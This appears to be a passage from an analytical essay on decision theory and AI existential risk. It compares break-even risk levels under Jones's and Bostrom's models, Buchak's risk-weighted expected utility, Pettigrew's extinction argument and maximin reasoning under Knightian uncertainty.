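In the simplest model, consumption grows only while the AI is running. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year at other times and spreads the risk over the years of use. Near log utility, these changes shorten the best period of use from 37 years to 15. When γ is 2 or 3, the planner no longer uses the AI, because ordinary growth will eventually produce much of the same wealth safely.

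Houlden also considers a six-month pause for safety research that cuts AI's annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, when AI would bring 30% growth. The pause is worthwhile only when γ is close to 1 and either the discount rate is low or the safety gain is the larger of the two. In the best case it adds about 3.3% to the value of the future, while a wasted pause lowers it by around 0.4%. A more cautious planner, with a higher γ, gains less from a pause because they would use the AI only briefly and so have less risk to reduce. Houlden later found a mistake in a separate calculation of the ideal length of a pause, and with the corrected code, pausing is optimal in more cases.

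The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, questions why an AI that could double lifespans would not also change the birth rate. If it raised population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk would be 52%, compared with about 30% in the original model. Even faster growth could justify accepting certain doom, which harsimony takes to mean that extra people should have diminishing value too. Using the logarithm of the population lowers the acceptable risk to 36%, and a more sharply curved function lowers it to 8%.

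The 36% figure is not very reliable. To simplify the algebra, harsimony sets the starting population to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the people alive today add nothing to the total. Shifting a utility scale up or down usually doesn't affect which choice is best, but here it changes how bad doom is compared with other outcomes.

Readers on LessWrong raised broader objections in the discussion of *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*. One thought it naive to assume that everyone would share equally in the benefits, and said the paper's point could be made just as well without the mathematics. Another complained that the paper leaves out digital minds, which might copy and modify themselves and might not tire of wealth as humans do. The same reader said it also leaves out the main argument against extinction, the loss of the long-term future.

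The complaint about digital minds is fair. The complaint about the future is only partly right, because Jones includes later generations and shows what happens when the planner discounts them less. Without the mathematics, few people could have guessed that infinite wealth is worth only a 2.6% risk when γ is 3, or that halving the death rate matters ten times as much.

Jones points out that his model gives no extra weight to extinction, which may be its most serious omission. His planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk.

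### Diminishing value in years of life

Bostrom applies a similar curve to years of life. He assumes that the utility of living *x* years is proportional to $x^{1-\gamma}$, where *x* is adjusted for discounting and quality of life. He tries γ values of 0.15, 0.26 and 0.35, drawing on studies in health economics.

He does not report what these values would do to his original comparison between 40 and 1,400 undiscounted years, but it is easy to calculate. The break-even risk becomes

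$$1-\left(\frac{40}{1400}\right)^{1-\gamma}.$$

| γ | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 0.15 | 95% |
| 0.26 | 93% |
| 0.35 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 30% |

Within Bostrom's range, diminishing value lowers the acceptable risk by only a few percentage points. The 3% gamble remains worth taking until γ reaches about 0.99.

The effect on the 99% gamble is larger than one would expect from these figures. With a γ of 0.26, life after superintelligence would have to be about 14 times as good as life now to justify that gamble, instead of 2.9 times. This is because a hundredfold increase in utility takes about 500 times as many good years.

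Bostrom's published results assume a 3% discount rate and that life after superintelligence is twice as good. Under these assumptions, a γ of 0.26 lowers the break-even risk of an immediate launch from 72% to 61% and slightly lengthens most waits. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4 when the starting risk is 50%, and from 13.2 years to 14.4 when it is 99%. The biggest changes are in borderline cases. With safety progress of 1% a year and a starting risk of 50%, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 4.4 years.

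Jones's γ describes how much people care about being richer while they are alive, and Bostrom's describes how much they care about living longer, so Bostrom's lower γ doesn't mean that his people are less risk averse than Jones's. One person can have a γ of 2 for consumption and 0.26 for years of life. Jones's planner has a γ of zero for years of life, since the model adds them up without any diminishing value apart from discounting.

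Death also enters the two models differently. In Bostrom's model, immediate doom means living zero more years, which is a point on the utility curve. If γ were 1 or more, that point would be infinitely bad and no risk of doom would be acceptable. Jones can use a γ of 2 or 3 because he values death separately, through $\bar u$.

A ceiling on utility does not guarantee caution either. Bostrom also tries an exponential curve with a ceiling, and it gives broadly similar waiting times, although it can imply much more caution when the possible benefits are very large. Applied to undiscounted years, this curve gives a break-even risk of about 85% even if success means living for ever, because 40 more years of life are only 15% of the way to the ceiling. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, life today is already six-sevenths of the way there, which leaves much less to gain.

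### How fast does value diminish?

The evidence for a γ of 2 or more is weaker than the precise break-even risks suggest. Jones defends such values by citing common practice in economics and the unappealing results of lower values. The second reason is a little circular if the model is meant to find out how much risk to accept. harsimony says people's measured γ is around 1.5 but cites no source. In Jones's model, that value gives a break-even risk of about 10% for fast growth and 17% for infinite consumption, more than twice the figures for a γ of 2.

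Evidence from everyday choices may never be enough to determine whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. Doubling someone's income is a large change by the standards of most people's lives, yet the break-even risk for it is between 6% and 10% at all three values, so telling them apart would take very precise measurements. For infinite wealth, however, the break-even risk falls from 100% if γ is 1 to 8% if γ is 3.

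The ceiling, $\bar u$, could also be too low. Houlden repeats the economist Phil Trammell's point that new products keep changing what money can buy. A billionaire 1,000 years ago could not buy antibiotics or a flight to another continent. If AI invents things that nobody can buy today, $\bar u$ might rise over time, and the gains from AI would be larger than an estimate based on today's goods.

The break-even risk also depends on the value of a statistical life, because the more people value being alive today, the less they should risk for money. In his work on safety spending, Jones tries figures from $5 million to $15 million. With a γ of 2, going from the lowest figure to the highest would cut the break-even risk for infinite consumption from about 12.5% to about 5%.

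Bostrom's estimates have the advantage of coming from studies of length of life, the good he is modelling. Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005) fitted curves to the value people place on different lengths of life, and Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues (2006) found that a power function, the type Bostrom uses, predicted best. Bostrom reports that estimates of the exponent 1 − γ usually fall between 0.65 and 0.85. But applying these estimates to 1,400 years extrapolates far beyond any life that people have experienced. Some people might grow bored after 200 years, while others might value life just as much if they had good health and new things to do.

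Bostrom's range also implies a surprisingly high tolerance for risk at ordinary lengths of life. He remarks that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Under his curves, they are right to refuse, but only by a small margin. With a γ of 0.26, a person should accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling their remaining years, a gamble many people would surely turn down.

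A higher γ can't easily explain the most cautious answers, though. Häggström guessed that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. If diminishing value were the only reason, their γ for years of life would have to be about 0.997. They would then also refuse an operation that had a 0.3% chance of killing them and would otherwise extend their remaining life from 40 years to 80. Few people are that cautious about surgery. If Häggström's guess is right, people are probably giving extra weight to the bad outcome itself, or objecting to a gamble that would kill everyone else as well.

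## What changes if bad outcomes get extra weight?

Ben valued a 50% chance of $100 at only $40 because he treated the 50% chance of nothing as if it were 60%. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility generalizes this kind of caution. Besides probabilities and a utility function, it gives each person a *risk function*, which sets how much a chance of doing better counts for them.

Such caution lowers the risk worth taking for AI, though it rarely rules out the 3% gamble if flourishing would be much better than the status quo. It can also count against preventing extinction. Richard Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022) argues that if some possible futures are worse than extinction, a moderately cautious person may have reason to prefer a higher chance of extinction to a lower one.

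### How the weighting works

Buchak's formula builds on a second way to calculate expected utility, which gives the same answer as the usual weighted average. This method starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the gamble guarantees at least that much. It then goes through the other outcomes from worst to best, adding each one's improvement over the previous outcome, multiplied by the chance of getting that outcome or a better one.

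Suppose a medical treatment gives a patient 10 more years of life with a probability of 50%, 20 years with 30%, and 60 years with 20%. The patient is sure of 10 years, has a 50% chance of at least 10 more, and has a 20% chance of another 40. Multiplying each gain by its probability and adding the results gives 10 + 5 + 8 = 23 years, which is the ordinary average.

Buchak changes one step. Before multiplying, she applies the risk function *r* to each chance of doing at least that well. If *u*₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, *u*ₙ that of the best, and *q*ᵢ the chance of an outcome at least as good as number *i*, the value of the gamble is

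$$u_1 + r(q_2)(u_2-u_1) + r(q_3)(u_3-u_2) + \dots + r(q_n)(u_n-u_{n-1}).$$

The function must give 0 for a chance of 0 and 1 for a chance of 1, and it must never fall as the chance rises. If *r*(*q*) = *q*, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. A cautious person's function lies below that line. With *r*(*q*) = *q*², for example, a 50% chance counts as 25% and a 20% chance as 4%, so the treatment is worth 10 + 2.5 + 1.6, or about 14 years.

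The AI gamble has only one improvement, from doom to flourishing. If doom has a utility of zero, building is worth *r*(1 − *p*)*F*. For a risk function of the form *q*ᵏ, the break-even risk is

$$p^* = 1-\left(\frac{S}{F}\right)^{1/k}.$$

With *q*² and Bostrom's 40 and 1,400 years, the break-even risk falls from about 97% to 83%. If the status quo is half as good as flourishing, it falls from 50% to 29%. The table also shows the case from Jones's model in which AI brings infinite wealth but no extra years of life, and γ is 2. (These figures are not Buchak's own. They come from putting other people's numbers into her formula.)

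| Exponent *k* | Value of an even chance of $100 | Break-even risk: 40 or 1,400 years | Break-even risk: flourishing twice as good | Break-even risk: infinite wealth only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected utility) | $50 | 97% | 50% | 7.1% |
| 1.32 (Ben) | $40 | 93% | 41% | 5.5% |
| 1.5 | $35 | 91% | 37% | 4.8% |
| 2 | $25 | 83% | 29% | 3.6% |
| 3 | $12.50 | 69% | 21% | 2.4% |

An exponent of 2 already makes someone very cautious. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) points out that a person with that exponent who values every dollar equally would refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. As the exponent rises without limit, the weighting approaches Cara's maximin rule, under which only the worst outcome matters.

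Giving bad outcomes extra weight slightly weakens the case for the gamble with a 3% chance of doom and greatly weakens the case for the one with a 99% chance. A small chance of doom counts for roughly *k* times as much, so someone who squares the chance of flourishing treats a 3% chance of doom as about 6%. Flourishing then has to be 6% better than the status quo instead of 3%, which is still a small improvement. In the 99% gamble, the same person treats a 1% chance of flourishing as 1 in 10,000. A 1% chance of 1,400 years is then worth about seven weeks, compared with 14 years at expected value, and flourishing must be 10,000 times as good as the status quo to justify the gamble.

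Giving bad outcomes extra weight also strengthens the case against not building AI if the status quo is dangerous. Suppose flourishing is twice as good as a safe status quo, but the status quo has a 5% chance of ending in extinction. For someone who squares the chances of avoiding extinction, that danger raises the break-even risk of building from 29% to 33%. For someone who maximizes expected utility, it raises the break-even risk by 2.5 percentage points.

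### The difference from diminishing value

Pettigrew's counterpart to Ben is Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She chooses a nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species over one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Her caution, like Ben's, can't come from diminishing value. A power risk function explains her choice if its exponent is just over 1.03.

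In the AI gamble, however, the two kinds of caution can give the same break-even risk. Bostrom's curve for years of life matches a power risk function whenever 1 − γ equals 1/*k*, so squaring the chances (*k* = 2) has the same effect as a γ of 0.5.

For the same reason, extra weight of this kind explains Häggström's guess no better than curvature did. A person who valued every year equally would need an exponent of more than 300 to refuse a 1% risk of death for the prospect of living to 1,000. With that exponent, a 99% chance of $100 would be worth about $4. If people would refuse, the more likely reason is that they are thinking of everyone else who would die.

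### The Allais choices

Adding a third outcome makes it possible to tell curvature and extra weight apart. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that are now the best-known evidence against expected utility. Both involve drawing one of 100 numbered tickets. The first choice is between A and B, and the second is between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
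|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people choose A, a guaranteed million, over B, which puts that million at risk. Most also choose D over C. Both will probably pay nothing, so people see little harm in going for D's larger prize.

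No utility function can produce both preferences. A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other 11 tickets, choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D. Expected utility adds up the utility from each ticket separately, so anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D.

Risk-weighted expected utility allows both preferences. Suppose someone squares the chances and gives the three prizes utilities of 0, 1 and 2. A is then worth 1 and B is worth 0.9801 + 0.01, or 0.9901. D is worth 0.02 and C is worth 0.0121.

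A result by the economist Matthew Rabin (2000), also described in the encyclopedia, provides a different argument for the theory. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich they were. If the only reason is that each extra dollar is worth less to them, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount, even billions, and hardly anyone is that cautious. A risk function that treats a 50% chance of winning as 47% explains the first refusal without implying the second. With that function, and if every dollar has the same value, the person would accept the second bet for a prize of about $1,130.

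It is harder to settle whether the Allais choices are reasonable or just common. The philosopher James Joyce attributes them to two irrational tendencies: people feel losses more strongly than gains, and the wording of a choice affects what they count as a loss. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) accepts that this may be true of some people. She cites a small study by Oliver (2003) that used health outcomes instead of money. Of its 38 participants, 14 made choices like those Allais described. Among the seven of them who explained both choices, two gave reasons that fit Buchak's theory, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's explanation, and three gave a mixture.

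Better evidence for Buchak comes from experiments by MacCrimmon (1968), who asked people to choose between written arguments for and against the Allais choices. Only 40% of participants made those choices, but 80% in one experiment and 50% in another thought the argument for them was more logical. Buchak adds that people tend to keep these preferences, unlike circular ones, after hearing the case against them. This suggests that many people endorse the reasoning on reflection, though it can't show that they are right to. Figures of around 40% also cast some doubt on the claim that most people make the Allais choices.

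### Objections to the theory

The Allais choices violate the *sure-thing principle*, which says that if two options have the same result in some circumstances, those circumstances should not affect the choice between them. The corresponding rule for lotteries with known probabilities is called *independence*. Many decision theorists find both principles obvious. Ticket 50 pays the same whether I choose A or B, so the amount it pays seems irrelevant to the choice. Buchak argues that the amount matters because it affects the gamble as a whole. A million dollars on tickets 12 to 100 makes A completely safe, and a person may reasonably value that safety. She keeps the weaker principle that an option is better if it is better in every possible circumstance.

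Critics reply that people who break the sure-thing principle can lose money when they make choices in sequence. Suppose B pays one dollar more than A on tickets 12 to 100, and someone still prefers A. Before the draw is revealed, they learn whether their number is above 11. If it is, B pays more. If it isn't, B offers a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, which they prefer to A's certain $1 million. Either way, they would pay a small fee to switch to B, although they could have chosen it for free at the start.

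Buchak replies that only a naive person would be caught like this. Someone who looks ahead could decline to find out about the ticket, or could make a plan at the start and keep to it. Both solutions have drawbacks. The first can mean paying to avoid useful information, so a government that reasoned this way might in some cases prefer not to see the results of a safety test, even if the test were free. The second means acting against one's preferences when the time comes. Rachael Briggs, who reviewed Buchak's book, counts such sequences against the theory, but thinks they must be weighed against its ability to explain preferences that expected utility can't.

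Joyce describes a similar problem for a man called Jacob, who squares his chances and values every dollar equally. One bookmaker offers to sell him a bet with a 30% chance of paying $1 for 10 cents, and another offers to buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. Jacob could accept both offers and be certain of making 40 cents. But if he considers them separately, he refuses both, because he would pay at most 9 cents for the bet and want at least 51 cents to sell it. Buchak answers that a sensible person who knows both offers are coming would consider them together and accept. If he doesn't know, he misses some money through ignorance, which is not irrational.

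Thoma and Weisberg object that a guaranteed $1 million is not really safe, because a millionaire's life can still go well or badly. This matters more for Buchak's theory than for expected utility theory, because her formula gives a different answer if you replace several outcomes with their average. When Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, a person who squares the chances prefers B to A, and her theory no longer explains the Allais choices. Buchak replies that bell curves are the wrong shape, because a million dollars mainly makes the worst lives less likely. She also thinks that people in a thought experiment take the prizes at face value, so her theory still captures their reasoning.

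The break-even risk is still 83% when lifespans are uncertain, so the figure doesn't depend on treating 40 and 1,400 years as guaranteed, though the same objection could also be raised here. Bostrom's model assumes a constant yearly chance of death. For someone who squares the chances, uncertainty about lifespan then halves the value of both lives, from 40 years to 20 under the status quo and from 1,400 to 700 with success.

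The objection that Buchak's theory violates *betweenness* is harder to answer. Betweenness is the principle that if two options are equally good, tossing a coin to choose between them is just as good as either. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) raises this objection and defends betweenness as a requirement of reason. At the break-even risk of 83%, someone who squares the chances is indifferent between 40 certain years and the AI gamble, but values a coin toss between the two at only 23 years. The paper also criticizes both Buchak's theory and expected utility for not letting a person's attitude to risk depend on the size of the stakes. Many people are probably more cautious about extinction than about a $100 bet, and the risk function can't represent this because it depends only on probabilities.

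### When extinction is not the worst outcome

If doom is the worst thing that can happen, a cautious person has at least some reason to reduce its probability. Pettigrew drops the assumption that doom is the worst outcome. His argument is a challenge to *longtermism*, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and make it a good one. Longtermists usually support their view with expected value. Pettigrew accepts their account of which futures are good and asks what follows if they replace expected value with Buchak's theory.

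He imagines four possible futures and measures them in years of human life lived with extraordinary pleasure. In the best, ten billion people at a time live such lives for a billion years. In the worst, the same number suffer for just as long, perhaps as slaves of a small ruling class. He assumes suffering can be as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. The other two futures fall between these extremes. One is extinction within a century, and the other is a broad middle category that includes short happy futures and long mediocre ones.

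| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight if *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donor can do nothing, give to the Happy Future Fund, or give to the Quiet End Foundation. The fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The foundation, which works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises the chance of extinction by the same amount. In both cases the chances of the other three futures change in proportion to what they were before.

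Expected utility strongly favours donating to the Happy Future Fund. A long happy future is 100 times as likely as a long miserable one, so making survival more likely does far more good than harm. The donation adds about a billion years of extraordinary life in expectation, compared with about 7,000 years of ordinary life from saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness.

A donor with an exponent of 1.5 reaches the opposite ranking, with the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second, and the Happy Future Fund last. As the last column of the table shows, the miserable future now has almost five times the weight of the happy one, despite being 100 times less likely. Preventing extinction makes both futures more probable, and for this donor the added chance of misery outweighs the added chance of happiness.

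Pettigrew calls an exponent of 1.5 moderate, since Sheila would then give up an even chance of 100 species for a guaranteed 36. The ranking already reverses at about 1.41. Ben's exponent is 1.32, so he would still give to the Happy Future Fund, but he would switch to the Quiet End Foundation if he valued the coin toss at $37 instead of $40.

Pettigrew also argues that donors who are not risk averse should defer to the caution of the people their choices affect. But he does not tell anyone to donate to such a foundation. He writes "I confess, I don't know" about what follows overall, and he expects many readers to treat the conclusion as proof that one of the premises is false.

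Whether or not its premises are true, the argument shows that caution about risk differs from caution about extinction. Giving bad outcomes extra weight reliably favours preventing extinction only if extinction is close to the worst possible outcome.

### How much depends on the numbers?

Pettigrew considers several sources of value that his utilities might leave out. Counting animals or digital minds leaves his result unchanged if it multiplies every utility by the same factor, and strengthens it if most of those minds would exist only in the long futures. Art and science might make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. But hastening extinction would still rank first if the happy future were 2.5 times as good as he assumes at an exponent of 1.5, or eight times as good at 1.6.

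Pettigrew thinks people value humanity for what it might achieve, such as art, love and happiness, so he disagrees with anyone who might say that its existence is valuable in itself, even in misery. In the miserable future, humanity never achieves those things. He grants that most people want humanity to survive, but thinks they want it to survive in a decent condition, so a miserable future would frustrate their wishes as well as making people suffer.

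The assumption that suffering can be as bad as pleasure is good is more open to dispute. If the miserable future were less than about 40% as bad as the happy one is good, a donor with an exponent of 1.5 would switch back to the Happy Future Fund. Some people would instead give the miserable future more weight, because they think extreme suffering outweighs any amount of pleasure.

Pettigrew also varies the probabilities. The chance of extinction doesn't affect the ranking at exponents of 1.5 or more, and the size of the donation's effect hardly matters. The chance of the miserable future matters much more. He considers donations that also improve the future if humanity survives, roughly doubling the chance of the happy future and making the miserable one several times less likely. At an exponent of 1.5, a fairly small improvement is enough for a donor to prefer the Happy Future Fund. At 1.7,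 the Quiet End Foundation ranks higher until the miserable future is almost five times less likely, and at 2 it still ranks higher when that future is nine times less likely.

The conclusion doesn't hold much beyond that. If the miserable future had a probability of one in a billion instead of one in ten million, the middling future would outweigh it, and hastening extinction would come out ahead only if the exponent were above 200. Nobody can reliably tell these two probabilities apart.

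The shape of the risk function matters at least as much. In Pettigrew's example, the weight of the miserable future rises by only half, while that of the happy future falls more than 300-fold. So the result comes mainly from neglecting a small chance of something wonderful. Choices about birds and coin tosses reveal little about how people treat a chance of 1 in 100,000. Under the function *r*(*q*) = 0.4*q* + 0.6*q*², for example, an even chance of 100 species is worth 35, the same as under Pettigrew's. But the happy future gets 25 times the weight of the miserable one, and the Happy Future Fund is easily the better choice. Both functions satisfy Buchak's conditions, so moderate caution alone does not imply Pettigrew's conclusion.

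### Other ways to avoid a miserable future

Even a donor who accepts all of Pettigrew's numbers might have a better option than giving to the Quiet End Foundation. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024) that a donor could work directly against things that might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. For the same reduction in the chance of misery, making good or middling futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever the donor's attitude to risk.

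They also doubt that anyone could bring about human extinction peacefully. People want children, and the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement expects to fail because he would need everyone in the world to comply. The realistic routes to extinction are violent or reckless, like nuclear war or a rush to advanced AI, and could instead leave survivors in a worse world.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh then describe a puzzle that makes the theory look less attractive. Suppose two planets have civilisations, ours and another. There is a 70% chance that both become utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance that both become dystopias, worth −100 each. An extinct planet is worth zero. Someone who squares the chances values the future of one planet at −2, so they would rather it had no civilisation. If humanity died out now, the other planet would still face the gamble, for a total value of −2.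 If humanity waited before dying out, it would have a 50% chance of developing the means to prevent civilisation on the other planet too. Waiting has a value of −15.5, which is worse than dying out now, even though it might avoid a second unacceptable gamble.

This is the betweenness problem again. An even chance of −2 or zero should be worth something between −2 and zero, but here it is worth much less than either. The example is far-fetched, but the decision about AI also involves waiting to see what becomes possible. A theory that can rate an option lower merely because it adds a chance of a middling result is a doubtful guide to that kind of choice.

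Futures worse than extinction matter for AI because advanced AI might disempower humanity without killing it, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh note. Suppose that one in every hundred futures in which humanity survives transformative AI is as bad as flourishing is good. In the 3% gamble, a person with a power risk function would still welcome a small fall in the chance of doom unless their exponent were above about 150, because survival would almost certainly mean flourishing. In the 99% gamble, the limit is only about 2. Flourishing is then so unlikely that a very cautious person gives it almost no weight and sees a slightly better chance of survival mainly as an extra chance of misery. Such a person would have more reason to improve the lives people would lead if they survived than to make survival more likely.

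## What does judging by the worst case recommend?

Cara's maximin rule, which compares options only by their worst outcomes, rejects both the 99% gamble and the 3% gamble if the status quo is safe. If the status quo could also end in extinction, all three options have the same worst outcome, and the rule doesn't favor any of them.

Few decision theorists would use maximin when they know the odds. Its defenders recommend it when the odds are unknown, which may be the case with AI. Several milder rules also handle unknown odds, and they can lead to opposite recommendations from the same range of estimates.

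### Only the worst outcome counts

Doom is the worst outcome of both gambles, so both score zero, while a safe status quo scores *S*. A gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of doom would score zero too.

However, no real status quo is completely safe. If there is even a tiny chance of extinction without AI, extinction is also the worst outcome of not building it, so all three options tie. Someone who cares only about their own survival can hardly avoid this tie, because they could die tomorrow whatever anyone builds.

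The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), had a way of breaking ties between societies, which the economist John Harsanyi describes in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). If the worst-off people in two societies fare equally well, Rawls compares the second-worst-off, and so on. We can break ties between choices the same way, by comparing their next-worst outcomes. If the worst outcome is extinction whether or not we build AI, this tie-break favours building it, because the next-worst outcome is then flourishing, which is better than the ordinary survival we could expect otherwise. So a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction in the status quo makes the rule recommend building AI even at a 99% chance of doom, when it would otherwise forbid the gamble at 3%.

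### How the probabilities disappear

As the exponent *k* in Buchak's theory grows, the break-even risk against a safe status quo falls towards zero, and the theory approaches maximin. If the status quo has its own chance *e* of extinction, and *S* is its utility if humanity survives, the break-even risk becomes

$$p^*=1-(1-e)\left(\frac{S}{F}\right)^{1/k},$$

which falls towards *e*. The table uses Bostrom's 40 and 1,400 years.

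| Exponent *k* | Break-even risk, safe status quo | Break-even risk, status quo with a 5% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| 10 | 29.9% | 33.4% |
| 100 | 3.5% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| Limit as *k* grows | 0% | 5% |
| Maximin | rejects any risk | all options tie |

An extremely cautious person with a finite exponent chooses whichever option is less likely to end in extinction. They would take the gamble with a 3% chance of extinction if the status quo had a 5% chance. That rule is clear and usable, but under maximin the two options tie, because extinction is the worst case for both.

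Judging by the worst case also removes the preference between the two gambles. At any finite exponent k, the 3% gamble is worth 97ᵏ times as much as the 99% gamble, because flourishing is 97 times as likely. That ratio is 97 for someone who maximises expected utility (k = 1) and about 9,400 for someone who squares the chances (k = 2). The ratio keeps growing with caution, but both values shrink towards zero, and at the limit both are exactly zero.

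Harsanyi thought that ignoring probabilities in this way was "extremely irrational". He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in the city and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash, so maximin requires the New York job, however rare crashes are and however good the other job is. Anyone who lived by the rule could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. (Harsanyi had to assume that the New Yorker could not die of anything else. Otherwise maximin would produce a tie here too.)

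Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but only where expected utility gives nearly the same advice. On Bostrom's figures, both rules recommend against the 99% gamble, assuming the status quo is safe. They differ on the 3% gamble, where following maximin means giving up more than 1,300 expected years of life per person to avoid a 3% chance of losing 40 years. If those figures were reliable, Harsanyi's objection would be decisive.

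### When nobody can state the odds

Harsanyi's traveller knows that planes rarely crash. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished cases like this, which he called risk, from cases in which people cannot measure the probabilities. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) defines *Knightian uncertainty* as a situation in which people can identify the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

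Rawls, whom Sunstein quotes, recommended maximin only when people have no reliable probabilities, care very little about gaining more than the minimum they can guarantee, and face alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner later used these conditions to defend a precautionary principle for problems like climate change. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the odds, it seems foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50.

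AI comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities. Sunstein says a probability known only to lie between 1% and 99% is close to pure Knightian uncertainty, and that is the range Hinton gave for an AI takeover. Sunstein also asks whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and describes frontier AI as a case of "radical uncertainty", in which people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. That would be a problem for maximin as well, since nobody can pick the worst outcome from an incomplete list.

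Whether there is little to gain from AI depends on what it would provide. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, the status quo is worth 93% as much as a future of unlimited wealth, so someone who expected only wealth from AI might not care much about missing it, while someone who expected 1,400 years of life would care a great deal. Sunstein thinks that eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". There is less to lose if caution only delays AI. On the impersonal view, a few decades are trivial next to a billion-year future, so its supporters could readily accept a delay, but not the loss of AI itself.

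Doom is an outcome that people could hardly accept, but Rawls's argument also needs a safe alternative. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. If governments wrongly refuse to sign, humanity goes extinct. If they wrongly halt, they lose AI's economic, medical and military benefits, and may fall behind countries that ignore the treaty. The first loss looks much worse, which favours signing. But signatories could still face doom if a country that ignores the treaty builds superintelligence. A halt offers the guaranteed minimum that Rawls had in mind only if it works everywhere and nothing else can destroy humanity.

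Gardiner adds that people should consider only realistic threats. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree. This restriction can break the tie between AI and a slightly dangerous status quo. For example, if only chances above 1% count, a 0.1% chance of extinction without AI is ignored, and maximin again rules out the 3% gamble.

The recommendation then depends mostly on where the cutoff is set. If the cutoff is 1%, a 0.9% chance of doom would not count at all, while a 1.1% chance would outweigh any benefit. Sunstein notes that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic also requires knowing something about its probability. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes a similar problem with proposals to protect any AI that has a significant probability of being sentient. People who can't tell which side of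 the threshold an AI falls on can't apply the principle with confidence.

### What does playing safe cost?

Economists often object that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein replies that this objection doesn't apply under pure Knightian uncertainty, because there are no probabilities to be averse to. He accepts that it can hold when people know the range of probabilities and all of them are small, such as 0.02% to 0.05%.

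Sunstein proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Rough answers are often possible without probabilities. If a new technology might gain society $2 billion a year but might also lose it $10 million, regulators following maximin would ban it, but Sunstein thinks they could sensibly allow it. Where the options have similar worst cases and one has a vastly better best case, he would consider *maximax*, which means choosing the option with the best possible outcome. Like the tie-break, that reasoning would favour AI over a status quo that might also end in extinction.

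Sunstein also imagines a society that faces as many as a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other hazards that are very bad but not catastrophic, and up to 90% likely. Maximin could lead it to spend everything on the first few catastrophes and leave nothing for the rest. A government that applied the rule to AI would also have to apply it to engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and might not be able to afford all three.

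His conclusion is still fairly cautious. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when nobody knows the probability of a genuine catastrophe and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he lists AI among his examples. He writes, "And if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it." Strong measures need not mean a ban, and he warns regulators not to forget that a technology might produce miracles. Earlier writers offered genetically modified crops and nuclear power as good cases for maximin, and he points out that those examples now look badly out of date.

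Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, distinguishes two milder versions of the *precautionary principle* that don't depend on the worst case alone. Under the weak version, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to avoid precautions. Under the strong version, if people cannot rule out serious harm, they must take serious measures to prevent it.

The weak version counters the claim that governments should leave AI alone until somebody proves it dangerous. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) criticizes opponents of regulation for using scientific uncertainty to make this claim, and argues that the existential threat from AI could in theory require precautionary regulation under international law. But someone who accepts the weak principle could still take the 3% gamble if they also took sensible precautions.

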